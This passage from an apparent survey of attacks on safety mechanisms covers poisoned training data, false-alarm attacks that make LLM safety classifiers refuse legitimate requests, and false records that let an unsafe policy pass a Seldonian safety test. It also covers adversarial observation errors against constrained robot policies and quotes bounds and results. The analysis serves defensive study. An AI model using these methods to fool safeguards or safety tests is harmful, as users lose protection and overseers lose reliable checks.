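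Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against corrupted training. One removed inactive parts of the network and raised the share of certified answers for marked images from 16 to 38 percent, still far below the 91 percent for ordinary images. The other two did not detect the corruption because they are designed to find a mark that pushes answers toward one particular label. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the full workload, and that designers should look for guarantees on how often an attacker can trigger it. A safety filter such as GUARDIAN, which becomes more cautious as its position estimate becomes less certain, would benefit from a similar limit.

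The safety classifiers that screen requests to language models have the same problem. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) points out that attackers can exploit false alarms as well as missed dangers, by making a safeguard reject a particular user's legitimate requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) extends this to classifiers that also screen images. It reports harmless-looking images that consistently trigger false alarms, so people who innocently include one in a request are refused.

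Without a safeguard, nobody could cause these refusals, and a stricter threshold makes them easier to cause. Suppose a harmless request has a safety score of 0.97. To cause a refusal, an attacker has to lower the score by just over 0.02 if the threshold is 0.95, but by more than 0.47 if it is 0.5.

### False records in a safety test

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) measures how much false data the final test in a Seldonian algorithm can tolerate.

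The test uses runs recorded under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. It weights each run by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, as Conformal Policy Control does. It then subtracts a margin for sampling error from the estimate, and the new policy passes if the result is at least as high as the old policy's performance.

Ozisik and Thomas applied the test to a simple navigation task and to a simulation of diabetes treatment. In both, the new policy was worse than the old one and should have failed. With 1,500 genuine records, it almost always did. They then added false records chosen to do as much damage as possible. When the test used one common way of weighting the records, 49 false ones, about 3 percent of the total, were enough to make the unsafe policy pass. A single false record was enough when the test used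 another method, which divides by the sum of all the weights.

This fragility comes from the weights, not the margin, because a single run with an enormous weight can dominate the estimate. The margin makes the attack slightly harder. In the navigation task, the old policy scored 0.797 and the new one 0.728, a difference of about 0.07. At 95 percent confidence, the second method subtracts a margin of about 0.03, so false data has to raise the estimate by 0.10 instead of 0.07.

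For the first method, Ozisik and Thomas prove that $k$ false records among $n$ genuine ones can raise the test's result by at most

$$w_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight, $\delta$ is the accepted failure probability, and scores range from 0 to 1. With 1,500 genuine records, one false record and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the bracket is about 0.00068. If the largest weight is 100, one false record can add up to 0.068, nearly the whole difference between the two policies. If the largest weight is 10, it can add only 0.0068.

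Their remedy, Panacea, follows from this formula. It caps every weight according to the largest number of false records the user expects and the largest increase the user will tolerate. At the strictest setting tested with the first method, the unsafe policy never passed, however many false records they tried. With the second method, the attack needed 65 false records instead of one to succeed in the diabetes simulation, and it never succeeded in the navigation task. At the most lenient settings, Panacea gave no protection in the diabetes simulation.

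These experiments gave Panacea the exact number of false records, which a hospital wouldn't know. The cap also reduces the weight of genuine records, so the algorithm more often rejects a good new policy and keeps the old one. Ozisik and Thomas did not study attackers who want the test to reject a good policy. Such an attacker would exploit the test's caution, much as someone who places an object by the road exploits a planner's caution.

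Without the safety test, an attacker wouldn't need false test data, because an unsafe policy could go into use whenever training selected it. The test therefore moves the weakness from the training data to the smaller set of data behind the guarantee. A failure there may be harder to notice, since people have less reason to watch a policy that has passed a test with 95 percent confidence. The question is now relevant to more systems, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same kind of test in training language models.

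### Small errors at the limit

An attacker can also disturb a policy while it runs, without attacking the guarantee. Liu and colleagues, who proved that the best policy in a tempting problem uses its entire cost budget, also tested how small errors in a policy's observations affect it. They trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots with the PID Lagrangian method. In the run task, a robot earned reward for moving fast but had to stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. In the circle task, it earned reward for following a large circle but had to stay in a smaller region.

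Liu and colleagues then changed each observed quantity by at most 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. For the attack in the table, they chose the changes that would raise the policy's reward the most. Such changes can also cause violations, because every tempting policy breaks the constraint. The last two columns show results for policies trained under this kind of attack, a defence called adversarial training. Each figure is an average over 50 runs of each of five trained policies.

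| Task | Cost, no errors | Cost, with errors | Reward, no errors | Reward, with errors | Cost with errors, after adversarial training | Reward without errors, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 561 | 625 | 0.04 | 498 |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 78.8 | 346 | 359 | 6.6 | 226 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 703 | 714 | 1.6 | 596 |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 447 | 296 | 1.7 | 275 |
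| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 20.0 | 707 | 122 | 2.4 | 358 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 187 | 232 | 3.0 | 123 |

In four of the six tasks, reward rose while cost increased sharply, so an operator who watched only reward would have seen nothing wrong. In the other two, a large drop in reward would have revealed the attack.

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the violations in several tasks, but it reduced the reward earned in error-free conditions by 11 to 49 percent. Training with random errors was much less effective. In the car's run task, policies trained that way still had a cost of 184 under attack, so a policy that copes well with ordinary sensor noise may have little protection against errors chosen by an attacker.

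It is tempting to blame these results on operation at the limit, since a car that drives just below the speed limit needs only a small push to exceed it. This probably contributes, but Liu and colleagues did not compare policies with different margins. Their theory also points to an older cause. If an attacker disturbs a single observation, the expected future cost rises by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p\,C + \frac{\gamma\,C}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

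where $L$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations, $\epsilon$ is the size of the error, $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, $C$ is the largest cost of a step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 10.0 if the machine is about to enter an unsafe state ($p = 1$) and 9.9 if it can't do so in one step ($p = 0$). Halving $L$ halves the bound in both cases. A policy's sensitivity to its inputs therefore matters much more to this guarantee than its immediate distance from danger, and neural networks were sensitive to small input changes long before anyone trained them under safety constraints.

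Liu and colleagues' attacks used the policy's own networks, but more recent work shows that an attacker needs less information than that. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had no access to the networks and learned about the policy only from 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and practice in a similar simulator. They tested five tasks with three error sizes each. In 12 of the 15 combinations, their attack caused more cost than any other attack with the same limited access. In seven of those 12, it also caused more cost than attacks that used the policy's internal estimates of reward and cost.

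This weakness is partly new. Unlike recordings of an unconstrained policy, recordings of a constrained one contain information about what it avoids, so developers who publish safe demonstrations to help others train safe robots may also help attackers.

The two studies report conflicting results on defences. Fan and colleagues found that adversarial training gave inconsistent protection, while penalising the policy for changing its actions in response to small input changes reduced the damage. Liu and colleagues had found that this kind of penalty worked poorly in most of their tasks, although in the car's run task it cut the cost under attack from 184 to 12. The studies used different attacks, so their results don't establish which defence is better. A designer would have to test both against several attacks, including some not used in training.

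### Is an unconstrained system easier to harm?

Defenders of formal margins can reply that attackers would do even better without them, which is usually true of attacks meant to cause physical harm. The car in Liu and colleagues' run task could earn more reward by speeding, so training it without the speed limit would reward speeding even with no attacker present. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that ordinary task requests could lead humanoid robots into situations that their safety filters couldn't resolve, but a robot without a filter would have had no protection in those situations either.

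A trained policy weakens the reply somewhat, because it uses up distance that a less efficient machine would have kept. Suppose an untrained warehouse robot passes workers at a measured distance of 3 m. An attacker would have to create an error of more than 2 m to bring it within 1 m of someone. The trained robot passes at a measured 1.5 m, so an error of just over 0.5 m is enough. If the sensor already overestimates the distance by 0.3 m, the attacker has to add only a little more than 0.2 m. The margin still helps, since without it any overestimate would be enough, but the engineers can't count on the full 0.5 m to protect against attacks if ordinary errors already use part of it.

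The reply is much weaker for attacks meant to stop a machine. Eight of the nine planner flaws depend on caution, and so do false refusals by a safeguard. Stopping is also not always safe. Wan and colleagues warn that a sudden stop can lead to a rear-end collision and a stationary car can block traffic.

An attack on availability can also become an attack on safety. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* warns that repeated false alarms may lead frustrated users to switch a safeguard off. The attacker then faces the unconstrained system without having to defeat the safeguard. Operators are less likely to switch it off if the fallback is tolerable to work with, for example if a stopped car can creep past an obstacle under a remote operator's supervision, or if a person can quickly review a refused request.
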